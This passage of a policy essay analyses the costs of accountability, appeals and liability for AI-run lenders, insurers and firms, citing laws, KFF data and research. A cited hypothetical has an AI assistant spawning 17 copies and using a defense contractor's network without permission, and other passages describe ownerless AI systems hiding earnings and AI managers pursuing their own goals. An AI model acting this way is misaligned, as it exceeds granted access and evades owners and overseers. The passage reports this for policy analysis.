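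Testing the whole system takes more runs. With 2,500 pairs of files, testing one factor costs $3,000 and testing a hundred costs $300,000, as much as the audit. Paired tests can find an effect like the one for religion, which auditors who read single files would probably never find because each letter looks reasonable by itself. When Arcuschin and colleagues planted 40 hidden biases in a model, their method detected 34, but it can still miss any factor that nobody thinks of testing.

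A lender also has a reason not to test whether religion affects its system's credit decisions. US law forbids refusing credit because of religion, so an officer who finds such an effect must fix the system or knowingly send applicants letters that give false reasons for refusal. If he never runs the test, he can sign the same letters believing they are true.

The lender could avoid the problem by letting AI collect the documents and a simple scorecard make the decision. The reasons would then be faithful by design. But if the scorecard let through one more bad loan per thousand approvals, the lender would lose $3.5 million a year, more than eight times the combined cost of the letters, records, officer and audit. Giving true reasons may therefore cost a lender far more in lost accuracy than in wages. It may also not help the applicant much. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that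 when several grounds each justify a refusal, correcting the one in the letter does not change the decision.

### Whether assigned responsibility pays

Putting someone in charge of a result might benefit the organization itself, which would help answerability survive without penalties. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with AI agents. The researchers gave the same software tasks to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

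In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14.

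With the three most capable models, the share of cases caught was 35 to 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With the two weaker models, the gap was about 5 points or less. The researchers traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program and were less likely to test the whole program, notice the missed patients or try to fix the fault. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the difference.

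Mutual review did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety. When one programmer was made safety lead, with authority to change any file, the share of cases caught rose by about 26 points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. The evidence was weaker for a news recommender. Teams scored 3 to 17 points lower on safety than single agents, but diffusion of responsibility explained part of the gap with only one model.

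The gain in safety raised the hospital's costs. An extra 26 points means treating about 7.4 more patients per hundred, at an additional $3,500 each, or about $26,000. The hospital would come out ahead only if each missed case cost it more than $3,500, for example through lawsuits. Because the researchers deliberately made safety conflict with the budget, the experiment can't show that assigning responsibility saves money. But it suggests how it might, since a team in which nobody tests the finished product will probably also miss faults that lose the firm money, though the study did not measure this.

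The safety lead was itself an AI agent, so an AI-run lender could get the same benefit from a few lines of instructions, without employing anyone. The lead had a duty and the power to carry it out, but no patient or regulator could question it. The experiment therefore supports assigning responsibility inside an organization, but it gives a firm no selfish reason to make a person answerable to outsiders.

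### The White House Accord

Competitors can also adopt answerability together, so that none of them bears the cost alone. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of safeguards for the most advanced models:

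- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on December 3. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

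This sets a minimum standard for answerability by requiring somebody to check, somebody to report and somebody to receive the report. It doesn't require any company to slow down or to have people approve what its AI systems do. Anthropic had already made a similar change on its own when it replaced its duty to pause with a duty to publish reports. Checks and reports burden a developer much less than delaying a model, which probably explains why six competitors could accept them in one document.

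The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Microsoft, Amazon and China's developers have not signed it, so its minimum standards do not cover every rival.

Nobody can yet verify much of it either. In early December the first deadline was still weeks away, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company hires its own auditor, and the reports go to a committee of the company's board. Anthropic's policy is stricter when it requires outside review, because the reviewers must publish their findings.

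### Who can detect a false reason

The survival condition gives different results for sending reasons and for sending true reasons. A letter costs a cent, and every refused applicant notices if none arrives. Because detection is almost certain, even a small fine is enough to make organizations keep sending letters.

Giving true reasons costs the lender more. About 3,000 of the audited files are refusals, and checking them takes $90,000 of the audit budget. Paired tests of a hundred factors bring the total to $390,000 a year. The lender earns $200 from each wrong refusal it corrects, so if its model makes 6,000 a year, correcting a third of them covers the cost. If a better model makes only 600, correcting all of them brings in $120,000, and the expected penalty for false reasons would have to make up the other $270,000. If the regulator catches one offender in ten each year, the fine must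 be $2.7 million.

An applicant can detect some false reasons, such as a poor credit history when she has always paid on time, but she can't tell when a reason has been left out, because she never sees how the system would have treated her with a different name or address. The lender and its vendor can find out, but they gain little from doing so, and it is unclear who is responsible if they don't. Agarwal and colleagues note that Regulation B dates from a time when lenders wrote their own notices, and they leave open which party is accountable when the reasons come from another company's model.

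An outside auditor makes the AI developers more likely to be caught, but the accord attaches no penalty to what the auditor finds. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." Unless a law backs that warning, the expected penalty is whatever investors, customers or an angry administration choose to impose.

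A regulator of lenders is in a better position because it could run the paired tests itself. Testing ten factors, chosen without notice, would cost it about $30,000 in AI work per lender. If yearly tests made detection nearly certain, a fine of $270,000 would be enough. The regulator would need a legal right to test the lender's actual model and a way to confirm that the same model decides real applications.

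## Contestability and the price of disputes

An applicant who learns the lender's true reasons for refusing her still doesn't have the loan. She needs an appeal that can reverse the decision. An appeal costs the lender far more than a letter giving reasons, because someone has to read her new documents, go through the file again and reply, but the lender pays only for the appeals that applicants bring.

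### What an appeal costs

Suppose 2 percent of the lender's 300,000 refused applicants appeal, and an officer spends an hour on each case. At $60 an hour, the 6,000 appeals cost $360,000 a year, or 36 cents per application. That is slightly less than the cost of answerability, and a small fraction of the $6 million it costs to have officers approve every application.

At this volume, appeals can pay for themselves. A corrected refusal brings in a loan worth $200 to the lender, so the lender breaks even if 30 percent of appeals uncover a mistake. That rate is plausible because applicants have information about themselves that the model lacks, and those with a good case are more likely to appeal.

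AI could change this because an applicant can give her refusal letter to a chatbot and have an appeal ready in a minute. If 30 percent of refused applicants did so, the lender would receive 90,000 appeals and have to spend $5.4 million on them, close to the cost of full human review. The table assumes that the model makes 6,000 wrong refusals a year, that a third of the wrongly refused applicants appeal when appeal volume is lower and all of them appeal when it is higher, and that officers recognize every mistake.

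| | 2 percent appeal | 30 percent appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 6,000 | 90,000 |
| Cost of hearing them | $360,000 | $5,400,000 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Profit from the extra loans | $400,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Net result for the lender | $40,000 gain | $4,200,000 loss |

Wrongly refused applicants are better off at the higher volume, because three times as many get their loans. But each correction costs $900 instead of $180, so contestability is cheap partly because few people use it. Under the survival condition, the lender would keep its appeals desk at the lower volume without any threat of punishment, but at the higher volume it would do so only if the expected penalty for closing the desk were at least $4.2 million a year.

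### How often patients appeal

Few people appeal American health insurance denials when they have to do it themselves. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers insurers' decisions about whether to pay for care already received, under plans sold on the federal website HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests for approval before treatment, under private plans for Medicare beneficiaries, most of whom are over 65.

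| 2024 | Marketplace plans (in-network claims) | Medicare Advantage (advance approval) |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | About 85 million | 4.1 million |
| Share of denials appealed | 0.3 percent | 11.5 percent |
| Share of appeals that changed the decision | 34 percent | 80.7 percent, wholly or in part |

Together, these rates mean that appeals reversed about one marketplace denial in a thousand and one Medicare Advantage denial in eleven. The gap may partly reflect different stakes, since a patient waiting for chemotherapy has more reason to appeal than one disputing a bill. Also, only 34 percent of marketplace enrollees in a 2023 survey knew that they could take a denial to an outside reviewer. Enrollees did so at least 5,881 times in 2024.

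The 80 percent success rate of appeals in Medicare Advantage probably overstates the share of all denials that were wrong. Patients with strong cases probably appeal more often, and KFF notes that some reversals may result from documents that were missing the first time. But patients did not appeal about 3.6 million denials. If even a fifth of those would have been overturned on appeal, insurers wrongly kept some 730,000 denials in place, nearly twice as many as they reversed.

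An insurer also has less reason than a lender to welcome appeals. A lender that corrects a wrong refusal gains a profitable customer, whereas an insurer that reverses a denial has to pay for the treatment. The insurer's private benefit from appeals is small or negative, so the standard depends almost entirely on the law. The insurer also profits from any obstacle that discourages an appeal, such as a form that is hard to find or a demand for documents by post. This kind of nominal compliance is hard to punish because each obstacle looks like ordinary administration.

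### Appeals written and decided by AI

The insurance figures show no surge of AI-written appeals so far. The share of Medicare Advantage denials that patients appealed rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.7 percent in 2023, then slipped to 11.5 percent in 2024, when chatbots were already in wide use. However, the data end in 2024, and KFF describes tools that help patients and doctors appeal as developing rapidly. The 30 percent in the lender example is therefore a possibility to plan for, not a forecast.

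If marketplace patients had appealed as often as Medicare Advantage members did, insurers would have faced about 9.8 million appeals in 2024 instead of 263,000. At the lender's $60 per case, the cost would have risen from $16 million to almost $590 million.

Organizations will be tempted to use AI to decide appeals written by AI. At 60 cents each, a second model could decide all 90,000 of the lender's appeals for $54,000, but it might repeat the first model's mistakes. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests the risk is especially high if the same system handles both stages.

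A cautious lender might let the second model grant appeals but never reject them. If the model correctly granted 5,000 and passed the other 85,000 to officers, those reviews would still cost $5.1 million, so this safeguard saves very little when most appeals are weak. Letting the model decide appeals saves a lot only if it can also reject them. If it rejected the 85,000 and a tenth of those applicants then asked for a person, the officers would cost $510,000. Alternatively, AI could organize the documents while people keep the decision. If that cut an officer's work on each appeal from an hour to ten minutes, staff time for all 90,000 appeals would cost $900,000.

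Some of the original decisions already involve AI. In January 2026, the US government began a six-state pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve certain services in advance under traditional Medicare, the part of the program the government runs itself. KFF reports that little is public about the technology, and that some states have started to pass laws that require a person to be involved when an insurer denies a claim.

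### From approval to review on request

Lawmakers have begun to stop requiring human involvement in every decision and to rely more on people's ability to challenge the result. The usual starting point is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

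The United Kingdom kept this article when it left the EU, but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which the government promoted as a way to increase economic growth. Organizations may now make most significant decisions without a person. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. An organization that makes a significant decision without a person must tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the decision. The Act treats a decision as fully automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement," so a signature from someone who never read the file should not remove these duties.

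For a lender that previously had an officer approve every application, this change could cut the annual bill from $6 million to $360,000 if only 2 percent of refused applicants appeal. The saving may be smaller, because some lenders could already automate under the contract exception. The applicant has to appeal before a person looks at her case.

The EU has considered a more limited change. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The Commission argued that accumulated rules had sometimes hurt competitiveness, and promised to preserve the protection of fundamental rights. The proposed Article 22 would state when fully automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also settle a dispute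 over the word "necessary" in the contract exception by allowing a lender to automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this abandoned a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' governments seem to have agreed at least in part. In June 2026, the Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), restored the original right and kept the duties to provide human intervention and a way to contest decisions. But it also kept the Commission's reading of "necessary," the part that matters most to a lender.

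The Digital Omnibus is not yet final. EU governments agreed on their position on October 21, and White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament come next. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* puts the number of amendments proposed by members of the Parliament at more than 1,000.

The June draft also addresses the number of disputes. Under the GDPR, organizations must handle people's requests free of charge, including challenges to automated decisions, unless a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive." The draft would extend this exception to requests made with a demonstrably abusive intention, and would treat complaints to data protection authorities similarly. An organization could charge a fee for such a request or refuse it. This might stop one person from sending hundreds of AI-written demands, but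 it should not stop 90,000 people from each sending one, since an honest appeal is not abusive just because a chatbot wrote it.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The act would have required organizations using high-risk AI systems to manage the risks and, according to Scace (2026) in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, to take various steps against algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations about its effect on the technology industry. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the state later faced pressure that included criticism from industry, a federal lawsuit and an executive order by President Trump against state AI laws. On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement. Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1 and passed it within nine days, according to the law firm Proskauer, and Polis signed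 it on May 14.

Colorado's new law drops much of the preventive work that the 2024 act required. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the new law's focus as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. The 2024 act already included a right to appeal, so Colorado mostly kept an existing protection rather than adding a new one in exchange. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the new law applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

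In all three places, the right to challenge a decision proved easier to keep than duties that apply before anyone complains. Judging by the cost figures, one reason may be that a right used by 2 percent of people is a small burden for industry. The same figures give reason to doubt that the compromise will last. If AI made appeals fifteen times as common, companies could use the same competitiveness arguments against appeals. Europe's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so Article 22 is not the only rule that keeps people involved there.

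### Who defends the right to appeal

A refused borrower can often apply to another lender in less time than an appeal would take, so she has little reason to campaign for better appeals. The first lender loses nothing when she leaves, because it had already turned her away. But if most lenders bought the same model, a borrower refused by one would be refused by nearly all of them, and an appeal might be her only way to get a loan.

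People who can't take their business elsewhere have more reason to defend the standard. A patient can't change insurers in the middle of a treatment, and a family on benefits has only one welfare office. Liberties, a civil-rights group campaigning on the EU package, cites the Dutch welfare scandal as a warning about automated decisions on benefits. In the United States, KFF found in January 2026 that two-thirds of insured adults regarded delays and denials by insurers as a major problem, and that a third had experienced a denial in the past two years. That is a large group of voters, and it includes people who would normally oppose regulation.

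Colorado's law protects some of these people. It covers insurance and essential government services, which California's comparable rules leave out, and gives broader appeal rights, though no right to opt out of automated decisions (DLA Piper, 2026). California's rules do cover lending and some other decisions, but only where technology substantially replaces human decision-making, so a lender might try to escape them by keeping a person nominally in charge. Doing so would help a lender less in Colorado, where the law applies whenever the technology "materially influences" the decision.

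Public anger doesn't guarantee enforcement, however. Insurers have to report their denials to the federal government, but KFF finds that the government has not used the data to oversee them. An insurer that makes appeals difficult therefore risks little, even though most of the public would like closer regulation.

### Where an appeal cannot help

Even a well-run appeals desk cannot help someone who has no standing to appeal. If the lender's model stops approving loans in one district, refused applicants can appeal, but a shopkeeper there who loses customers cannot, because the lender never made a decision about her. The rules in Europe and Colorado also protect the individual whom a decision concerns, and it is not obvious who can contest harm that spreads across a neighborhood.

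Others never learn that there was a decision. A borrower whose credit limit is $500 lower than it should be may think that everyone got the same offer, and the lender has a financial reason not to correct her. If it resets 700,000 limits every week and borrowers dispute one change in a thousand, it faces 36,400 disputes a year, which cost $2.2 million, as much as the AI work itself. A lender with no duty to notify borrowers could keep that cost near zero without rejecting any appeals. Colorado's attorney general has until January 1, 2027 to adopt rules on what organizations must disclose, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

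A right of appeal also has little value against an organization that the courts cannot reach. An online lender with no staff or property in the applicant's country can ignore her appeal and any court order that follows. Most applicants drawn by its lower prices will not notice that they lack an effective right of appeal until the lender refuses them.

Finally, an appeal may succeed too late. A lender can reverse its refusal after three weeks, but by then another buyer may own the house. Delay can do worse harm in medicine, where a patient's condition may deteriorate while the insurer reconsiders. The insurer then pays for the treatment it should have approved at the start, but compensation for any harm caused by the delay is a separate question.

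## Outcome accountability and organizations that cannot pay

Outcome accountability would make the insurer pay for the harm such a delay causes, whether a doctor, a clerk or an AI system made the decision. Of the four standards, this one looks best suited to competition because it prescribes no process. If a human-directed firm causes $500,000 of harm a year and its AI-run rival causes $300,000, the rival saves $200,000 a year by being safer.

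Courts impose this standard, so a firm also can't drop it by changing its procedures, but it can organize itself so that nobody can collect damages from it.

### Liability compared with safety rules

A government can make firms pay for harm afterwards or require precautions beforehand. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) bases the choice on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each method costs to administer.

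Differences in knowledge often favor liability, because a firm that runs an AI system every day usually knows more about its faults than a regulator does. That advantage shrinks if the firm bought the system from a vendor and can't inspect it. Administrative costs also tend to favor liability, since courts deal only with firms that have caused harm, while inspectors must visit careful firms too. The other two considerations favor regulation, because a mandatory safety test protects people even if the firm has no money and its victims would never find out who hurt them. Shavell concludes that the state should directly constrain activities with serious hazards to health or the environment.

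### A firm with $2 million

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) explains that such a firm treats any liability larger than its assets as equal to its assets.

Suppose an AI-run firm has $2 million in assets and a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 million in harm. A precaution that costs $100,000 a year would prevent an expected $500,000 a year in harm, so society is better off if the firm takes it. But the firm can lose only its $2 million, so its expected liability is $20,000 a year, and it saves $80,000 a year on average by skipping the precaution.

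| Firm's assets | Expected liability without the precaution | Average yearly result of skipping it |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $20,000 | $80,000 gain |
| $10 million | $100,000 | No difference |
| $50 million or more | $500,000 | $400,000 loss |

If the small firm and a well-capitalized rival each serve 10,000 customers a year, the precaution costs the rival $10 per customer, while going without it costs the small firm $2. The small firm can therefore charge up to $8 less per customer and still earn at least as much as the rival. Customers who switch to it save money, while most of the risk falls on other people.

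Accidents bankrupt careless firms too slowly to protect careful ones. Suppose two firms each have $2 million, earn 10 percent before paying for the precaution, and reinvest everything. In the first year, the careful firm grows 5 percent and the careless one 10 percent. Accidents destroy one careless firm in a hundred, which lowers their growth as a group to 8.9 percent. A careless firm that kept all its profits would pass $10 million after about 17 years and would then have a reason to buy the precaution. Its owners can keep it below that size by putting the profits into a second company.

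A negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care, reduces the problem. Suppose the precaution only halved the chance of an accident, to 0.5 percent. If firms must pay for all the harm they cause, the precaution is worth its cost only to a firm with at least $20 million in assets. Under a negligence rule the threshold falls to $10 million, because a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing if an accident still happens. But the court then has to decide what proper care is for an AI system, so the standard begins to prescribe a process.

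### Four ways to escape payment

For a firm that skips a precaution, the expected penalty in the survival condition is

*qF* = *p* × *s* × min(*y*, *h*)

where *p* is the chance of harm, *s* the chance that the victims sue successfully, *y* the assets they can reach, and *h* the harm. Liability fails whenever *s* or *y* is small, or *h* is larger than any firm could pay.

Thin capital reduces *y*. An AI-run firm can rent its computing power and employ nobody, so it may own little that a court could seize. A larger business can get the same result by splitting into smaller companies. One company with $20 million and ten such risks would buy all ten precautions, because each would save it up to $200,000 a year in expected liability. If it split into ten companies with $2 million each, they would buy none. In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Andres Knobel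 of the Tax Justice Network warns that AI agents could create hundreds of limited-liability companies, and proposes that every company have at least one human who is liable for it. A person with $50,000 would add only $500 a year to the expected liability in the example, although the threat of prison might still make that person careful.

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish defendants who can't pay from defendants nobody can find. Even a solvent firm would skip the $100,000 precaution if its victims had less than a one in five chance of suing successfully, because its expected damages would be less than 1 percent × 20 percent × $50 million, or $100,000. A court could compensate by multiplying the damages by five, but only a firm with $250 million could pay them.

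*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a hypothetical case to show how easily it could become impossible to trace who is responsible for an AI's actions. An AI assistant offers to improve a home internet connection. It launches 17 copies of itself and works with other companies' systems, and the household ends up using a defense contractor's network without permission. When the FBI calls three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and the remaining systems all deny responsibility.

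Some harm is too large for any firm to pay for. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. A large AI developer could pay far more than that utility, but not enough to cover a catastrophe that killed millions, and nobody would be left to sue after one that killed everyone. Courts award damages only after the harm, so damages protect people only if the prospect of paying them changes what the firm does beforehand.

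Defendants abroad can be rich and easy to identify, yet beyond the reach of the victims' courts. If an online lender keeps its money and servers in a country that doesn't enforce foreign judgments, *y* is close to zero for its victims elsewhere. A foreign government is even harder to sue, because states are generally immune from suit in one another's courts. A country can respond by seizing property within its borders, or by requiring a deposit before a foreign firm may do business there.

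### AI without an owner

Most owners who want to avoid liability do so through a company. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) considers owners who instead hide their connection to an AI system altogether. To outsiders, such a system would look like an independent business with no owner, but it could secretly pass its earnings to the person who built it. It could collect payments through an anonymous cryptocurrency address and pay for its own servers.

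The cost advantage Fagan describes comes from taxes. In his example, a service that prepares simple tax returns may go untaxed if nobody can trace its owner, and it can then undercut an identical service whose owner pays. Over time, services with known owners could decline. Escaping liability is a separate motive. If the $2 million firm earns $200,000 a year and the tax rate is 25 percent, hiding its owner saves $50,000 in tax but only $20,000 in expected liability, because the firm is already too poor to pay most of what it could owe. A well-capitalized firm would save more, since it could also stop paying for the precaution.

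Fagan's cases are hypothetical, and ordinary business requirements would make them harder to bring about. Listen Labs' agent couldn't even open an advertising account without a staff member showing an identity card. An ownerless system could pay someone to do that, but that person would give investigators a lead.

Fagan applies old property rules to bring such systems back under someone's control. If a system runs on a firm's private servers, the firm would own it. If it runs on a public cloud, it would belong to the first person to gain decrypted access, much as a wild animal belongs to whoever captures it. Governments or charities could pay bounties when capturing a system costs more than it is worth. This should work reasonably well for future taxes, because the new owner would pay them, but less well for past victims. Few people would try to claim a system if a $50 million debt came with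 it, but if the debt did not pass to the new owner, the victims would get nothing.

A system could also lose its owner by accident. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. They borrow a remedy from maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to satisfy a claim if its distant owner does not appear. A court could seize an AI system's money or "arrest" its software in the same way. The comparison is weaker for software than for money because, unlike a ship, seized software could keep trading elsewhere as a copy.

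### Minimum capital and compulsory insurance

The most direct remedy for thin capital is to require more of it. In the example, $10 million would be enough to make the precaution worthwhile, although the possible harm is five times as large. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) models individuals who differ in wealth and finds that the best requirement is always lower than the harm, because a strict one keeps out people whose activity would do more good than damage. A $10 million requirement would close a startup with $2 million, even if its service were worth far more than the $500,000 of harm it can be expected to cause.

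Capital is also expensive. If holding another $8 million costs the firm 3 percent a year, it pays $240,000 annually, more than twice the price of the precaution. A regulator who knew about the precaution could order it instead. The money must also still be there when the victims sue, but the fault that harmed them can also empty the firm's accounts. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the broker Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour.

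Insurance would let a small firm cover a large harm without owning $50 million. Few judgment-proof firms would buy it voluntarily. Full cover at a fair price would cost the firm $500,000 a year, and 96 percent of that would pay for losses it would otherwise leave to its victims.

The effect of compulsory insurance depends on whether the insurer can verify that a firm has taken the precaution. If it can, it charges $500,000 to a firm without the precaution and almost nothing to a firm with it, ignoring the insurer's own costs. The firm then buys the precaution, as its rich rival does. If the insurer can't tell, it has to charge the same premium with or without the precaution. A fully insured firm then has no financial reason to be careful, and the premium uses up assets it might otherwise have feared to lose. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance can then be worse than a capital requirement.

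AI systems are also hard to insure because firms that run the same model can have accidents at the same time. Insurers rely on accidents being mostly independent, so that the premiums of many firms pay for the losses of a few. If 1,000 firms run the same model and a faulty update causes a $50 million accident at each, the insurer faces $50 billion in claims at once.

Insurers have begun both to exclude AI risks and to sell cover for them. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI harms from general liability policies. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI system performs badly. An exclusion leaves the $2 million firm as judgment-proof as it was without a policy. If insurance were compulsory, the exclusion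 would keep the firm out of business, and insurers would effectively decide which AI-run firms could operate.

Neither remedy can cover a loss larger than firms and insurers can pay together, so preventing the largest accidents still requires safety rules. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that combining liability with safety rules is generally best, because regulators lack knowledge and firms may escape paying for the harm they cause.

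### Companies owned by people and run by AI

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp," a new kind of company run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Every action on its behalf would carry a digital certificate that others could check against a public registry, so victims could trace harm to the company and its owners.

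The proposal is also meant to influence the AI systems themselves. Whatever goals they pursue, they need money and computing power, and the A-corp holds both. If the A-corp harms someone and loses a lawsuit, the systems that run it have fewer resources, which gives them a reason to avoid harm even if none of them cares about the law. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to changing legal penalties, but no A-corp exists yet.

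This works only if an A-corp behaves like a single agent. Its AI managers have an incentive to give broad powers only to systems that share their goals, since any other system might spend the company's money on something else. Arbel and colleagues expect companies whose managers misjudge this to waste their assets and go out of business, leaving the companies with coherent goals.

That is plausible for mistakes that cost the company its own money. How quickly it works depends on how often badly organized companies fail. Suppose half of a group of new A-corps have incoherent goals, and 10 percent of these fail each year, compared with 1 percent of the rest. After ten years, incoherent companies would still make up 28 percent of the survivors, and new ones would keep arriving. Owners can also postpone failure by covering the losses, as investors often do with young companies. Andon Market was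 still open after losing $40,000 of its original $100,000.

However, selection can make organizations more coherent without making them more careful toward outsiders. The $2 million firm can skip the precaution precisely because it pursues profit with perfect consistency. A better-organized firm would calculate its expected liability more accurately and respond to it more reliably, but this helps the public only if that liability matches the harm.

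The owner's interests may also weaken the AI managers' incentives. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner whose goals differ from the managers' could take all the assets as dividends and close the company. A manager that expects this soon has little reason to protect the company's money from later lawsuits. They suggest that owners of successful companies might give AI managers some of the money to spend on their own goals, like a salary.

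By default, owners of an A-corp would risk only what they had invested. Arbel and colleagues argue that if a person could not practicably have prevented the harm, making that person pay would deter nothing. Their argument overlooks the decision to start the business. Shavell notes that firms shielded from full liability take too little care and also take up risky activities too often. An owner who can't control an AI system can still decide not to deploy it, and would consider that decision more carefully if her personal assets were at stake. Arbel and colleagues leave room for stricter rules. Courts could already make owners pay personally if they gave the company too little capital, and lawmakers could remove limited liability if experience showed a need.

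The proposal is strongest on tracing, but even there Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary registration to fall short, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, and some customers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They would eventually require AI agents to register before acting in public, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials. They list one-time catastrophes as an objection to their proposal but give no specific answer to it. Losing a company's bank account would do little to deter an AI system that expected to gain permanent control of what it needed.

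### Whether liability brings people back

A firm that actually has to pay for harm may keep people involved to reduce the bill. For the lender discussed earlier, reviewing a refusal costs $6 and a wrong refusal loses $200. If a court also made the lender pay $2,000 to each applicant it wrongly refused, an uncaught error would cost it $2,200. The table shows how much each review would then save the lender, using the same two models as before.

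| | No liability | One wronged applicant in ten collects | All wronged applicants collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model (2 percent errors, officers catch half) | $2 | $4 | $22 |
| Later model (0.2 percent errors, officers catch a fifth) | $0.08 | $0.16 | $0.88 |

With the earlier model, liability makes human review profitable only if enough applicants find out that the lender wronged them and then collect. With the later model, review isn't worth $6 even if all of them collect, because compensating every wrongly refused applicant costs $1.2 million a year and reviewing all refusals costs $1.8 million. Liability therefore preserves human review only while reviewers prevent enough harm to justify their wages.

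A lender that compensates everyone it harms might reasonably argue that nobody needs the reviewers any longer. This argument is more convincing for a lost loan than for a lost home or a death, because $2,000 can put the first applicant back roughly where she was. It also holds only if the court counts all the harm. Compensating refused applicants, for example, would leave out the shopkeeper whose customers can no longer borrow.

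Insurers and owners with money at stake may still demand some human control. They have good reason to want a few people who understand the system and can stop it, since those people cost little compared with a $50 million claim, but less reason to want an officer to approve every decision. Shavell observes that insurers can easily tie premiums to a safety device they can verify, but not to how well a company trains its operators. Similarly, an insurer can easily check that software blocks payments above a limit or that an officer signed each file, but it can't easily tell whether she read the files.

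## How the four standards fared when securities trading was automated

In American stock trading, an exchange that people ran by hand has already competed with rivals that ran on software. In early 2005, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled most of the trading in the companies listed there. By late 2009, three quarters of that trading took place elsewhere, mostly on automated systems. The software was much simpler than today's AI, but it too was faster than people and didn't need anyone to approve each trade.

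### Trading on the floor

Each stock on the floor had a specialist, a dealer who ran a continuous auction in it. Floor brokers brought customers' orders to the specialist's post and bargained in the crowd around it, while other orders arrived electronically. Investment Executive's *SEC settles with firms for violating securities laws, NYSE regulations* (2004) explains that specialists matched buyers with sellers and traded their own shares when supply or demand was lacking. In its order approving the exchange's later automation plan, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2006), which regulates these markets, put automatic trades at about 11 percent of the exchange's volume in 2005.

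The Congressional Research Service's *Trade-Through Rule Reform* reports that the exchange floor's largely manual process generally produced the best quote, while automated markets offered more speed and certainty.

The specialists' discretion also gave them a chance to cheat. The SEC found that from 1999 through 2003 some specialists repeatedly traded ahead of their customers or placed themselves between buyers and sellers who could have dealt directly, costing customers more than $158 million. In March 2004, the SEC (2004) announced that five specialist firms would pay almost $242 million.

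### The rule that made others wait

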